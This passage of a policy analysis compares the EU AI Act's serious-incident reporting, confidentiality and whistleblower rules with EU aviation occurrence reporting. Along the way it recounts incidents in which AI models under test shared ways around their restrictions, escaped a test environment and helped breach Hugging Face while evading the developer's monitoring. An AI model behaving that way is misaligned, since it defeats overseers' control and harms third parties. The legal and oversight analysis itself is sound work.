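- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The AI Office receives all the incident reports, yet four months after the Hugging Face breach it still had to ask the first of these questions, how many incidents the two companies had had. Counting the reports would not have answered it, because companies do not have to report near misses and can disagree with the AI Office about what counts as serious.

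A final incident report should partly answer the third question, since it has to describe the company's response. But the report is not due until 60 days after the company considers the incident resolved, so the Commission may not have received one for either company's breach by November.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. Its sources said these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some articles already call these requests an investigation, but Stanciuc's account of 6 December described formal proceedings as still to come.

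Bloomberg's sources said that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the investigations might not be about late or missing incident reports. The Commission would then not have to prove that each breach was a serious incident under the Act, but it would still face the dispute over whether the Act covers internal testing.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow up the requests with evaluations of the models and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers report about themselves. All four cases support this last demand, because much of what the AI Office knows about each event comes from the company responsible or from outsiders who happened to notice.

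### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Lawyers disagree mainly about two provisions of the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models that are on the market to report serious incidents.

Küsters, of the think tank CEP, concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model had not been released and the test was internal. He calls the gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before they release a model. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

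Bastians and Herbosch, by contrast, consider this breach reportable, and their position is easier to defend than Küsters suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol was already released and available in Europe, as the small-business association DIGITAL SME points out, so its provider had reporting duties. An exemption for work done before a model's release does not obviously cover tests of a model already on sale.

OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. But indirect involvement is enough under the Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol seems to meet that condition if it helped carry out the attack. OpenAI could argue that the version under test was not the product it sold, because it ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. That argument looks weak, because a model without its filters is still the same model.

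OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting if only the unreleased model had been involved. Such cases may become common. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own best models, and to run them internally with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if the model escapes and affects the EU market. The official counted the Hugging Face breach as such a case, and Euronews noted that it had affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

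There is a good case for this reading. The exemption is meant to let companies do research without following rules written for products, and a hacked company is no better off because the attacker was a prototype. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that ends up inside another company's systems has arguably become a real-world test, even though nobody planned it.

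But this reading has two weaknesses. First, Article 55 depends on whether a provider has placed a model on the market, and escaping from a test does not place a model on the market. Second, a company could not know in advance whether the Act applied to a test, because that would depend on whether the model escaped and whether its victims had customers in Europe. Anthropic's duty to report could then depend on where three organisations that it never meant to contact do business.

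The Commission's case therefore seems strong where a released model was involved, and much weaker where none was. Formal proceedings could settle the question, but a company that lost would probably go to court, which could take years.

Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify the matter sooner, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting mechanism. The Code and the guidance would help with signatories that want to cooperate, but neither could create a legal duty that the Act does not contain. Reliably covering incidents with unreleased models would therefore probably require amending the Act.

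### The Hugging Face breach as an aviation occurrence

If aviation's occurrence reporting rules had applied to the Hugging Face breach, the first report would not have arrived much sooner, but several other steps would have changed. The dates below assume that an OpenAI engineer learned of the company's role on 16 July, that everyone used all the time allowed, and that the events were on a list of reportable occurrences, as a rejected take-off is in aviation.

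| Step | AI rules | Under rules like Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers models under test sharing ways around their restrictions | Near miss; no separate report | The engineer reports within 72 hours, and the company within another 72 |
| Hugging Face detects an attack by an unknown model | No duty under Article 55 | Staff and company report what they saw |
| OpenAI learns of its role | First report due by 21 July | Engineer's report due by 19 July, company's by 22 July |
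| OpenAI analyses the breach | Updates every four weeks; final report 60 days after the company resolves the incident | Preliminary results due by 18 August; final results, in principle, by 19 October |
| Someone checks the response | The AI Office may ask for information | The authority must monitor the response and require more if it is inadequate |

The most important change is in the first row, where the authority would have heard about the problem before the breach. A report might not have prevented the attack, since it could have taken up to six days to arrive and the models resumed their behaviour within two. But OpenAI would have had to analyse the hazard and check whether its fix worked, and other developers might have had the same weakness.

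Under rules like aviation's, Hugging Face would also have had to report. A crew that has to avoid another aircraft reports the event even if it does not know who made the mistake, and the authority can later match the two crews' accounts. The AI rules depend on someone connecting the event to a particular model, so Article 55 did not require anyone to tell the AI Office anything between Hugging Face's discovery of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of its own role.

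Under aviation's rules, the fact that one of the models was unreleased would also have mattered less. Küsters notes that aviation's independent accident investigations cover test flights as well as certified operations. An event this serious would probably have led to such an investigation, whereas METR could examine the breach only because OpenAI agreed.

Aviation's rules would not have solved every problem in these cases. Their deadlines also start only when someone becomes aware of an event, so they would not have revealed what the agents were doing on DSEwiki while nobody was watching. Someone would also have had to add models under test exchanging ways around their restrictions to the mandatory reporting list before it happened. If nobody had, an engineer could still have reported it as a hazard through the voluntary stream.

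## Confidentiality and the use of reports for blame or fines

A report that explains what went wrong can help prevent the next incident, but it can also help someone sue or fine the company involved. EU aviation law deals with this conflict by restricting how reports may be used. The AI Act restricts who may see a report, but it does not stop the Commission from using it as evidence against the company that sent it.

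### What Article 15 of the aviation regulation allows

Article 15(1) of EU Regulation 376/2014 requires member states, organisations and EASA to keep the details of occurrences confidential. Under Article 15(2), they may use information from the reports only for the purpose they collected it for. They may not use it, or make it available, to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving aviation safety.

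Suppose a crew reports that it took off with ice on the wings because the de-icing company had run out of fluid. The airline can use the report to change its pre-take-off checks, but not to win a contract dispute with the de-icing company, because the dispute has nothing to do with safety.

When the Commission, EASA and national authorities analyse the European Central Repository, Article 15(3) also limits their use of the information to what their safety duties strictly require, mainly managing risks and studying trends.

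Article 16(5) still lets member states and EASA take any action necessary for safety, so an authority that read the report could stop departures from the airport until more fluid arrived, even if this cost the companies money. But fining the de-icing company based only on the crew's report would be hard to reconcile with Article 15, because a fine attributes blame.

Member states must also set penalties for breaking the Regulation. Recital 51 states that these should apply to anyone who misuses protected information.

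### Police, courts and injured passengers

After a fatal crash, a prosecutor might want to see every earlier report about the same type of aircraft. Article 15(4) requires aviation and judicial authorities to make administrative arrangements in advance for such cases. According to Recital 45, the arrangements should cover access to the reports in national databases and how judicial authorities may use them. They must seek the "correct balance" between justice and the continued supply of safety information. The Regulation does not define that balance, so prosecutors in two countries could get different answers to the same request.

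The Regulation leaves national criminal law in place and does not stop third parties from bringing civil claims, which Recital 43 describes as a matter for national law alone. Recital 44 lets member states forbid the use of reports as evidence against reporters in civil and criminal cases. This implies that courts may otherwise be able to use them, even though Article 15(2) forbids authorities and organisations from making them available to attribute liability. A passenger injured during the icy take-off could sue the airline, but whether the court could see the crew's report would probably depend on the country.

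A further exception applies to accidents and serious incidents that aviation safety investigators examine. Under Article 14 of Regulation 996/2010, a court or another competent authority may release protected records if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. It may release only what is strictly necessary.

### The RTL Nederland judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15 in a case about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A missile brought down the aircraft, which was flying from Amsterdam, over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. In January 2018 two companies belonging to the Dutch broadcaster RTL asked their government for documents that would show what it had known. The request included the 2014 reports about Ukraine in ECCAIRS, the software in which national authorities and the European Central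 Repository store occurrence reports.

The infrastructure minister found three reports in the Dutch database about events in Ukrainian airspace that year and refused to release them. The minister relied on Regulation 376/2014 and later also on a Dutch law that forbids publishing information from occurrence notifications. A Dutch court upheld the refusal in 2019. On appeal, RTL argued that the Regulation did not create an absolute ban, and that news organisations should in any case be able to obtain information of major public interest. The Dutch Council of State then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 15.

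The EU Court of Justice ruled on 18 January 2024 (Case C-451/22) that information national authorities hold about an aviation occurrence is confidential. According to the English text in *CJEU Case C-451/22 / Judgment* (2024), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), neither the public nor "even a media undertaking" has a right to it "in any form". A member state may therefore make the information completely confidential, as the Netherlands had done.

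In *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union found from the wording of Article 15 that it protects the authorities' own analyses and follow-up as well as the original reports. The Dutch court had wondered whether the Regulation's references to "appropriate" protection allowed some disclosure. The judges answered that the word describes the measures an authority takes to keep information confidential, not the degree of confidentiality.

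The judges also considered Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law. Article 20 of the aviation regulation keeps that law in force, except where the stricter rules on access to the European Central Repository apply. The judges concluded that the general right of access does not cover any occurrence information. The stricter rules give access only to certain groups that can help improve aviation safety, and journalists are not among them.

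The Court accepted that Article 15 limits freedom of expression and information, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Such a limit is lawful if it has a clear legal basis, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The judges found that Article 15 met these conditions. Journalists could still look for the same facts elsewhere, and confidentiality helped preserve the trust of the people who had to report. The Court had already accepted similar arguments about trust in cases on financial supervision and public procurement.

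The judges also noted that information can become public in other ways, since member states may publish anonymised occurrence reports, and safety investigators may inform victims' families and must publish a final report. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024), the authorities or courts initiate and control any such disclosure, which must be compatible with aviation safety.

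The court did not examine whether releasing these three reports would have discouraged anyone from reporting. There is a good argument for a general rule, because pilots cannot know whether an event they report today will be in the news years later. Pilots could not rely on a promise of confidentiality if a judge could release any report of sufficient public interest. But RTL wanted to know what the authorities had known. The ruling lets those same authorities decide whether to publish, and they have an obvious reason not to if they overlooked a warning.

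RTL's news company lost a second MH17 case in April 2026, together with the public broadcaster NOS and the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. The European Court of Human Rights allowed the Dutch government to withhold minutes of ministerial meetings and internal cabinet reports, according to Dutch News' *Government can keep MH17 cabinet papers secret, court rules* (2026). The case concerned cabinet papers rather than occurrence reports, and the court is not an EU body.

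### Confidentiality under the AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets, including source code, and other confidential business information. It also protects national security and the effective implementation of the Act, "in particular for the purposes of inspections, investigations or audits". The Code confirms that the AI Office will handle information from signatories in line with this article.

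AI companies have good reasons to want their incident reports kept confidential. A report on a cyberattack may describe exactly how someone got past a model's safeguards, which would help other attackers and competitors.

But Article 78 has no equivalent of aviation's rule that authorities may use reports only for safety. It limits disclosure to outsiders, and one of its reasons for secrecy is to protect investigations. The European Commission's online *Recital 167*, on confidentiality, gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Recital 33 of the aviation regulation instead concerns trust between the person who reports and the body that receives the report.

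### What "not an admission of wrongdoing" is worth

Recital 10 of the Code is the closest thing AI companies have to a promise about how others will treat their reports. In it, signatories "recognise" that a company can report a serious incident without admitting "wrongdoing".

The principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing has limited legal force. It appears in a recital of a voluntary code, in a sentence where the companies "recognise" it but the Commission makes no promise. A national court hearing a claim for damages is not a party to the Code. A company that has not signed cannot rely on the recital, but it could make the same point without the Code, because a report based on reasonable suspicion does not concede that the company broke the law.

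Even if the recital were binding, it would only prevent people from treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and they could still use the facts in it. Suppose a company reports that its engineers noticed a faulty safeguard on 3 May and that attackers used the fault on 20 May. The company has not admitted negligence, but a regulator may be able to argue negligence from those two dates alone.

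The recital still has some practical value for a company that is unsure whether an event was serious. The company can report the event and later argue that it was not serious, and the recital makes it harder for the Commission to treat the report itself as proof that the company thought it was.

### Using a report as evidence for a fine

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 300 million. The European Commission's *Article 101*, an online edition of the provision, lists four grounds. A provider must have intentionally or negligently:

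- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignored a request for information under Article 91, or answered it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- refused the access to a model that the Commission needs for an evaluation.

Causing a serious AI incident is not a listed ground for a fine. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken a rule, for example by failing to mitigate a systemic risk or to secure its model. An incident report could help prove this, because its root cause analysis describes which safeguards failed. Any data on near misses may also show that the company had earlier warnings, which is useful evidence of negligence.

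Neither Article 101 nor the European Commission's implementing regulation on proceedings under that article excludes incident reports as evidence. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Its Article 8(5) keeps some confidential documents from the company under investigation, but does not prevent the Commission from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". Article 8(10) limits how people who obtain documents through access to the case file, such as the company's lawyers, may use them, but does not limit the Commission's own use of a report.

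General EU law may offer a little protection. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has long held that the Commission can make a company provide facts and documents, even incriminating ones, but cannot force it to give answers that admit an infringement. An AI company could argue that the same principle applies to incident reports, but this would probably not help much, because most of the items required by Measure 9.2 are facts. The argument would be strongest for the root cause analysis, where the company has to explain why its safeguards failed.

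A report can remain useful as evidence for a long time. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continued, from the day it ended. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years, so many of the documents behind a report should still exist.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The company can then challenge any fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. These rights let the company dispute what its report proves, but they do not exclude the report from the case.

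### Whether the public can ask for AI incident reports

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents held by the Commission, which includes the AI Office. Aviation law exempts occurrence information from this regulation, but the AI Act has no such exemption for incident reports. A journalist can therefore ask for an AI incident report, and the Commission has to justify a refusal.

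The Commission would usually have grounds to refuse freedom-of-information requests. The law has exceptions for commercial interests and for the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It also has an exception for public security, which applies regardless of the public interest in disclosure. The Commission would probably reject requests about the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic while it was still deciding whether to open formal proceedings.

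A request might still succeed in part, because the Commission has to release any parts of a document that no exception covers. The date on which OpenAI reported the DSEwiki incident, which the Commission would not disclose in September, is very unlikely to be a trade secret. The Commission might argue that releasing it would harm an investigation, but it would have to explain how.

The public therefore has a stronger formal right to AI incident reports than to aviation occurrence reports. This helps accountability, but it gives companies another reason to write cautiously, since they cannot be certain which parts of a report will stay confidential.

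### The effect on candour

The AI Office receives incident reports and also prepares sanctions. Critics of such arrangements argue that they discourage companies from being open. A company that expects its regulator to use a report against it will have its lawyers write the report, and they may describe the event as narrowly as possible, leave out uncertain explanations and advise engineers not to put their suspicions in writing. The AI Office would still receive its nine items of information, but it might learn little from them.

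The information most useful for preventing incidents is often also the most incriminating. An early report that the models were sharing ways around their restrictions could have warned other developers, but it would have proved that OpenAI knew about the problem before the Hugging Face breach.

EU aviation law assumes that fear of punishment reduces reporting, and the Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in the RTL case. This partly supports the critics. But aviation's rules are mainly about individuals who fear for their jobs or their freedom, whereas a large AI company can treat a possible fine as a business cost. Companies also have other reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of the country's Medicare portal, and an EU fine is unlikely to have been its main concern.

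Defenders of the present rules can reply that providers can also be punished for not reporting. A missing or late report may infringe Article 55, and a misleading answer to a later request for information is a separate ground for a fine. *Recital 169*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, describes these fines as one way to enforce providers' duties.

A company's financial incentive to report an incident depends on how likely it is to be caught hiding it. Suppose a candid report carries a 40% risk of a EUR 100 million fine, an expected cost of EUR 40 million, while a company caught hiding the incident would be fined EUR 150 million. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding has an expected cost of EUR 30 million and is cheaper than reporting. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected cost of hiding is EUR 45 million and reporting is cheaper. Outside researchers who expose incidents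 therefore make the reporting duty more effective, even if they never speak to the AI Office.

Fines are less effective at improving what a report contains. The Commission can use the date to prove that a report was late, but it would struggle to prove that an engineer had a better explanation than the one the company submitted. Fines also do not encourage companies to report near misses, since they have no duty to report these separately and take on a legal risk if they volunteer one.

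Aviation companies are not immune either. The Regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, and its explicit ban on using reports as evidence in disciplinary and administrative proceedings protects reporters and the people they mention. An airline often reports to the same authority that licenses it and can restrict its operations.

Aviation manages without complete separation, which weakens the case for moving AI incident reports to a separate body. But this does not answer the objection about how authorities use the reports. Article 15(2) of the aviation regulation forbids using occurrence information to blame anyone, whether a company or an individual. The people who handle reports at the aviation authority must also work independently and try to prevent the reports from being used for other purposes. The AI Office has no comparable restriction.

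Copying Article 15(2) into the AI Act unchanged would create a different problem. Investigators establish the facts of a crash independently of the airline's reports, but a company's own account may be the best evidence available after a serious AI incident. If the Commission could not use any report to impose a fine, a company whose negligence had killed someone could make itself harder to fine by reporting everything it knew. A ban limited to near-miss reports would deprive the Commission of much less evidence, because companies do not have to send it those reports now.

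## Protection for the people who report

A mechanic who reports a badly fitted part may have fitted it. If the airline can dismiss that mechanic for the mistake, the next mechanic who makes one will probably keep quiet. Article 16 of the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 therefore protects people who report, including those who report their own errors. Staff at AI companies depend mostly on whistleblower law, which protects people who disclose suspected breaches of EU law.

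### From the reporter's name to the right to complain

Under Article 16, the people who handle reports inside an airline or other organisation must normally keep personal details, such as names and addresses, to themselves. They may share them with other staff only when "absolutely necessary" to investigate an occurrence and improve safety, but they can circulate the rest of the report with identifying details removed. Recital 34 suggests separating the department that handles reports from the rest of the organisation, so that a pilot's manager does not automatically learn that the pilot filed a report.

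Member states and EASA must keep personal details out of their own databases. Even without names, a colleague who reads the date, the route and the aircraft's registration can often work out who the captain was. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) acknowledges this problem, but notes that analysts may need the date, route and registration to understand an event. It also found that staff occasionally enter personal data in the European Central Repository by mistake.

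Under Article 16(6), member states may not bring proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" breaches of the law that they know about only because someone reported them. For example, if an air traffic controller reports accidentally skipping a required check, the aviation authority may not fine the controller for it. This protection does not apply if the authority also learned of the mistake another way, such as from a radio recording. National criminal law also takes precedence over this rule.

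If disciplinary or administrative proceedings do start, Article 16(7) bars the use of information from occurrence reports against the reporters or the people named in them. For example, an authority could use a radio recording to open a case against an air traffic controller, but it could not use the controller's own report as evidence against them.

Under Article 16(9), employers may not subject employees or contractors to "any prejudice" on the basis of what a reporter has told them. This protects anyone named in the report as well as the reporter. If a co-pilot reports a captain's error, the airline may not punish the captain because of that report. Otherwise, co-pilots would have to weigh safety against a colleague's career. But according to Recital 38, people should lose their protection if they had to report the event themselves and intentionally did not.

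An airline can still act on what it learns. Recital 36 allows measures needed for safety, so the airline could presumably send the captain for retraining, although the captain might see that as a punishment.

Each organisation must consult its staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on how it guarantees just culture. Each member state must name a body responsible for these protections. Staff who think their employer has broken the rules can complain to this body or inform the Commission, and the employer may not penalise them for doing so. The body can advise national authorities on remedies and penalties, and ask to review an organisation's internal rules before they take effect. Member states may protect reporters more strongly than Article 16 requires, and must report to the Commission every five years on how they apply it.

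### When the protection ends

Just culture does not excuse every kind of conduct. Under Article 16(10), the protections against proceedings, against the use of reports and against employers do not apply in two situations:

- (a) cases of wilful misconduct;
- (b) cases of "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take the care that the circumstances evidently require, if this causes foreseeable damage to a person or property or seriously compromises the level of aviation safety.

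Exception (b) is hard to meet because an employer has to show the disregard, the failure and the consequence. A mechanic who answers a phone call and then forgets to tighten a bolt has endangered an aircraft, but probably has not disregarded an obvious risk. A mechanic who sees a cracked part, knows that it could fail in flight and fits it anyway to finish the shift on time would probably lose protection. Even then, the rules on personal details apply, so the mechanic's name should stay out of the databases.

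Article 16 does not specify who decides whether conduct falls under an exception. The employer will often decide first, and the employee then has to challenge that decision. The Regulation's definition of just culture gives some guidance, since it rules out punishment for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training". An employer should therefore not judge a trainee by the standard expected of an experienced worker. Member states may apply the ban on proceedings without the exceptions.

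### Whether aviation staff trust these rules

When the Commission prepared the Regulation in 2012, it found that fear of repercussions was one reason people did not report. In its 2021 evaluation, the Commission did not measure whether that fear had declined, but it asked people in the industry about just culture, and the answers were mixed.

In a public consultation with 198 responses, a large majority agreed that the Regulation could foster a just culture, and most said they knew of a just culture body in their country. But when the evaluators asked about such a body at an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants had heard of one. People who answer a public consultation on an aviation regulation are probably unusually well informed, though the workshop was small and consisted largely of industry associations.

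Organisations appeared to be adopting the internal rules, but the evidence on whether they followed them was inconclusive. Some workshop participants described a few cases that seemed to directly contradict just culture.

Many member states had not designated a body to hear complaints from people punished for reporting, and only six had given theirs the rules it needed to do its work. In most of the EU, a pilot whose airline punished them for reporting therefore had a right to complain but no properly empowered body to hear the complaint. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against several states. Only seven states had any arrangement between their aviation and judicial authorities on how courts may use reports.

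The European Commission also warned that changes in employment could make people more afraid to report. Airlines increasingly hire crews through agencies or as self-employed contractors, and some pilots pay for the chance to fly. Article 16(9) covers contracted staff, but an airline can decline to renew a pilot's contract, and the pilot may find it very hard to prove why.

There is little later evidence on how staff feel. *Just Culture, a misunderstood ”success”?* (Bjørn and Grønlykke, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, is a qualitative study of how European airline captains understand just culture, so it cannot show how common fear is across the industry. The rise in the number of reports after 2015 does not show that people felt safer. It is consistent with growing trust, but the Regulation also made reporting duties clearer and more uniform.

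### What the Code promises AI staff

Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, signatories must promote a healthy risk culture. The text, as the European Commission published it, then gives seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture:

1. leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff;
2. staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them;
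3. the staff who assess risks have enough independence and the right incentives;
4. anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to do so;
5. staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
6. the company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
7. the company does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks.

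"And/or" connects the indicators, so a company could presumably comply with Measure 8.3 without meeting all of them. Not retaliating is an example of good practice rather than a separate duty. If a company dismissed one engineer for speaking out, the AI Office would have to argue that the company had failed to promote a healthy risk culture as a whole.

The seventh indicator covers many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. But it applies only to people who publish information about systemic risks or give such information to the authorities. It doesn't cover an engineer who only tells a manager about a mistake, although the second and fifth indicators suggest that a good company would welcome such a report.

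In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study on how to interpret this part of the Code. It covers Measure 8.3 in less depth than Measure 8.1, which concerns who is responsible for managing risk, because, according to the study, Measure 8.1 most needs clarification.

### The Whistleblower Directive

The Code leaves the legal protection of staff to Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblower Directive. The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the Directive explicitly covers the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Member states may take longer to adapt their national laws.

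Some AI problems already fell under the Directive before August 2026 because they also breached rules on matters such as data protection. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the whole AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. But the Commission warned, in a statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation until August 2026. An OpenAI employee who told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 would have taken that risk.

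The Directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also covers individuals who help them, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. An employer who dismisses or demotes a whistleblower has to prove that the report was not the reason. Remedies include reinstatement and full back pay. Whistleblowers are protected even if they were wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and showed a breach.

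Companies with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel for these reports, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may also go straight to an authority without telling their employer. Large AI companies with staff in the EU therefore need an internal reporting channel, but it is for breaches of the law, whereas an aviation organisation's channels are for dangerous events.

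Protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, regardless of citizenship. According to Koivula and Koch, it covers people who work abroad under an EU employment contract and people who work in the EU under a foreign one. But AIWI points out that an employee based in California would have no EU protection against retaliation. This is a large gap because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of their work in the United States.

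The whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, may protect American staff if they follow a separate procedure and their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. A report about a badly configured test environment would rarely show that.

Copying Article 16 into AI law would not close this gap by itself, because aviation's reporting duties also fall on organisations established in a member state. The EU could require providers to protect all staff who work on models sold in Europe, but it would struggle to enforce this against an American employer in a US employment dispute.

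Protection is also uneven inside the EU. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, the Commission found in July 2024 that every member state had implemented the Directive's main provisions, but that the quality of implementation fell short in several critical areas. The VoiceGuard project's *Needs Analysis Report* argues that remedies after retaliation have proved ineffective. It calls for court orders that stop retaliation before it happens, and for state-backed financial help. Reinstatement after two years in court may be of little use to an engineer if the technology has changed in the meantime.

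### The AI Office's whistleblower channel

In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter named whistleblower protection as a gap in EU law. They asked the AI Office to create and publicise a dedicated reporting channel. They wanted whistleblowers who use it to be able to communicate anonymously and to have the same rights as people who report to a national authority, including fixed response times, the option of going public and clarity about trade secrets.

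The channel, which opened in November 2025, is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can submit a report and documents anonymously in any EU language, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

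Three dedicated staff receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report on the outcome within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI considers this channel stronger than other EU-level channels because the Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that bind national authorities. AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies, so its assessment is not independent, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

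The channel thus meets the chairs' requests on response times and anonymity. The Directive protects people who go public if the authority has not acted properly within the time limit, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. But those time limits were written for national authorities, and it is unclear whether a late reply from the AI Office would also protect someone who goes public. Before the channel opened, Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to the EU.

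Whistleblowers may disclose trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. An engineer who describes how a model escaped may have to reveal how the company's security works, and would need a lawyer to judge how much detail is safe to include.

The AI Office also welcomes information about other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. Someone could therefore use the channel to report a dangerous activity that broke no law. The Office would treat the report confidentially, but the Directive might not protect the person who made it if their employer found out.

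### An engineer who misconfigures a test environment

Whistleblower law was written mainly for people who disclose that their employer has broken the law and wants to hide it. Aviation law also protects people who report an ordinary event in which nobody broke the law, or who admit to a mistake their employer didn't know about.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Paris sets up a sandbox on a Friday to test a model's hacking ability and forgets to block outgoing connections. Over the weekend, the model downloads some files from a public website. On Monday, the engineer notices, closes the connection and files an internal report. Nobody has been harmed. The engineer adds that the mistake was easy to make because the company's standard template leaves the connection open, and three other teams use it.

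The last detail is the most useful for safety, since the company can correct the template before another team makes the same mistake. But by including it, the engineer has also admitted the mistake to the company in writing.

Under the Directive, the engineer would need reasonable grounds to believe that EU law had been breached. An engineer who thought only that they had made a mistake would probably have no protection. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55 of the AI Act. The engineer could argue that the open connection was such a weakness. But lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers internal tests, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks arising only from a company's internal use of a model.

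Even if the Directive applied, it would protect the engineer only against retaliation for reporting. The company could argue that it had dismissed the engineer over the open connection rather than the report. It would have to prove this, but the engineer's own account would be good evidence in its favour.

The company could not make that argument under a rule like Article 16(9), which would bar it from penalising people because of the information they report.

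| What the engineer does | Whistleblower Directive | A rule like Article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the mistake without suspecting a breach of the law | Probably no protection | Protection |
| Reports the mistake as a suspected breach of the AI Act | Protection against retaliation for the report, but the company may argue that it is punishing the mistake | Protection, including against punishment based on the reported mistake |
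| Reports a colleague's mistake as a suspected breach | Protection for the engineer; confidentiality for the colleague | Protection for both |
| Opens the connection on purpose to save time, despite a clear ban, and later reports it | As in the first two rows | Probably no protection, because of the exception for wilful misconduct |

The Directive protects people better than Article 16 in some ways, since it shifts the burden of proof to the employer and covers job applicants and former staff. AI staff can use only the Directive, while aviation staff can use both laws when an occurrence also involves a breach of EU law, because the Directive complements the aviation rules in those cases.

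### Whether logs can replace people

A defender of the present AI rules could argue that protecting individuals who report matters less for AI than for aviation, because the duty to report falls on the company, and its logs can record a model's connections and outputs even if every engineer keeps quiet.

This argument is reasonable for harm to users. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose, the saved conversation will usually show more than any employee could, and there may be no individual mistake to confess. The argument is much weaker for events inside the company. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's own monitoring missed what its models were doing. Logs are useful only if someone checks them, and a person who knows that a connection was open can tell the company where to look.

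Logs are also a more reliable record of what a model did than of why people let it happen. In the Paris example, they would include the downloads, but not the engineer's warning about the template or a team's decision to skip a check to meet a release date. A company needs this kind of information for a useful root cause analysis, but staff are unlikely to volunteer it if they expect to lose their jobs.

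Although airlines routinely monitor flight recorder data, the EU also requires pilots to report safety occurrences themselves and protects them when they do. AI companies may record more than airlines, but someone still has to explain the records.

The company's duty to report also depends on its staff, because the Code's deadlines may not start until an employee speaks up. If an engineer and a manager disagree about whether an event was serious, the engineer may be the AI Office's only source other than the company.

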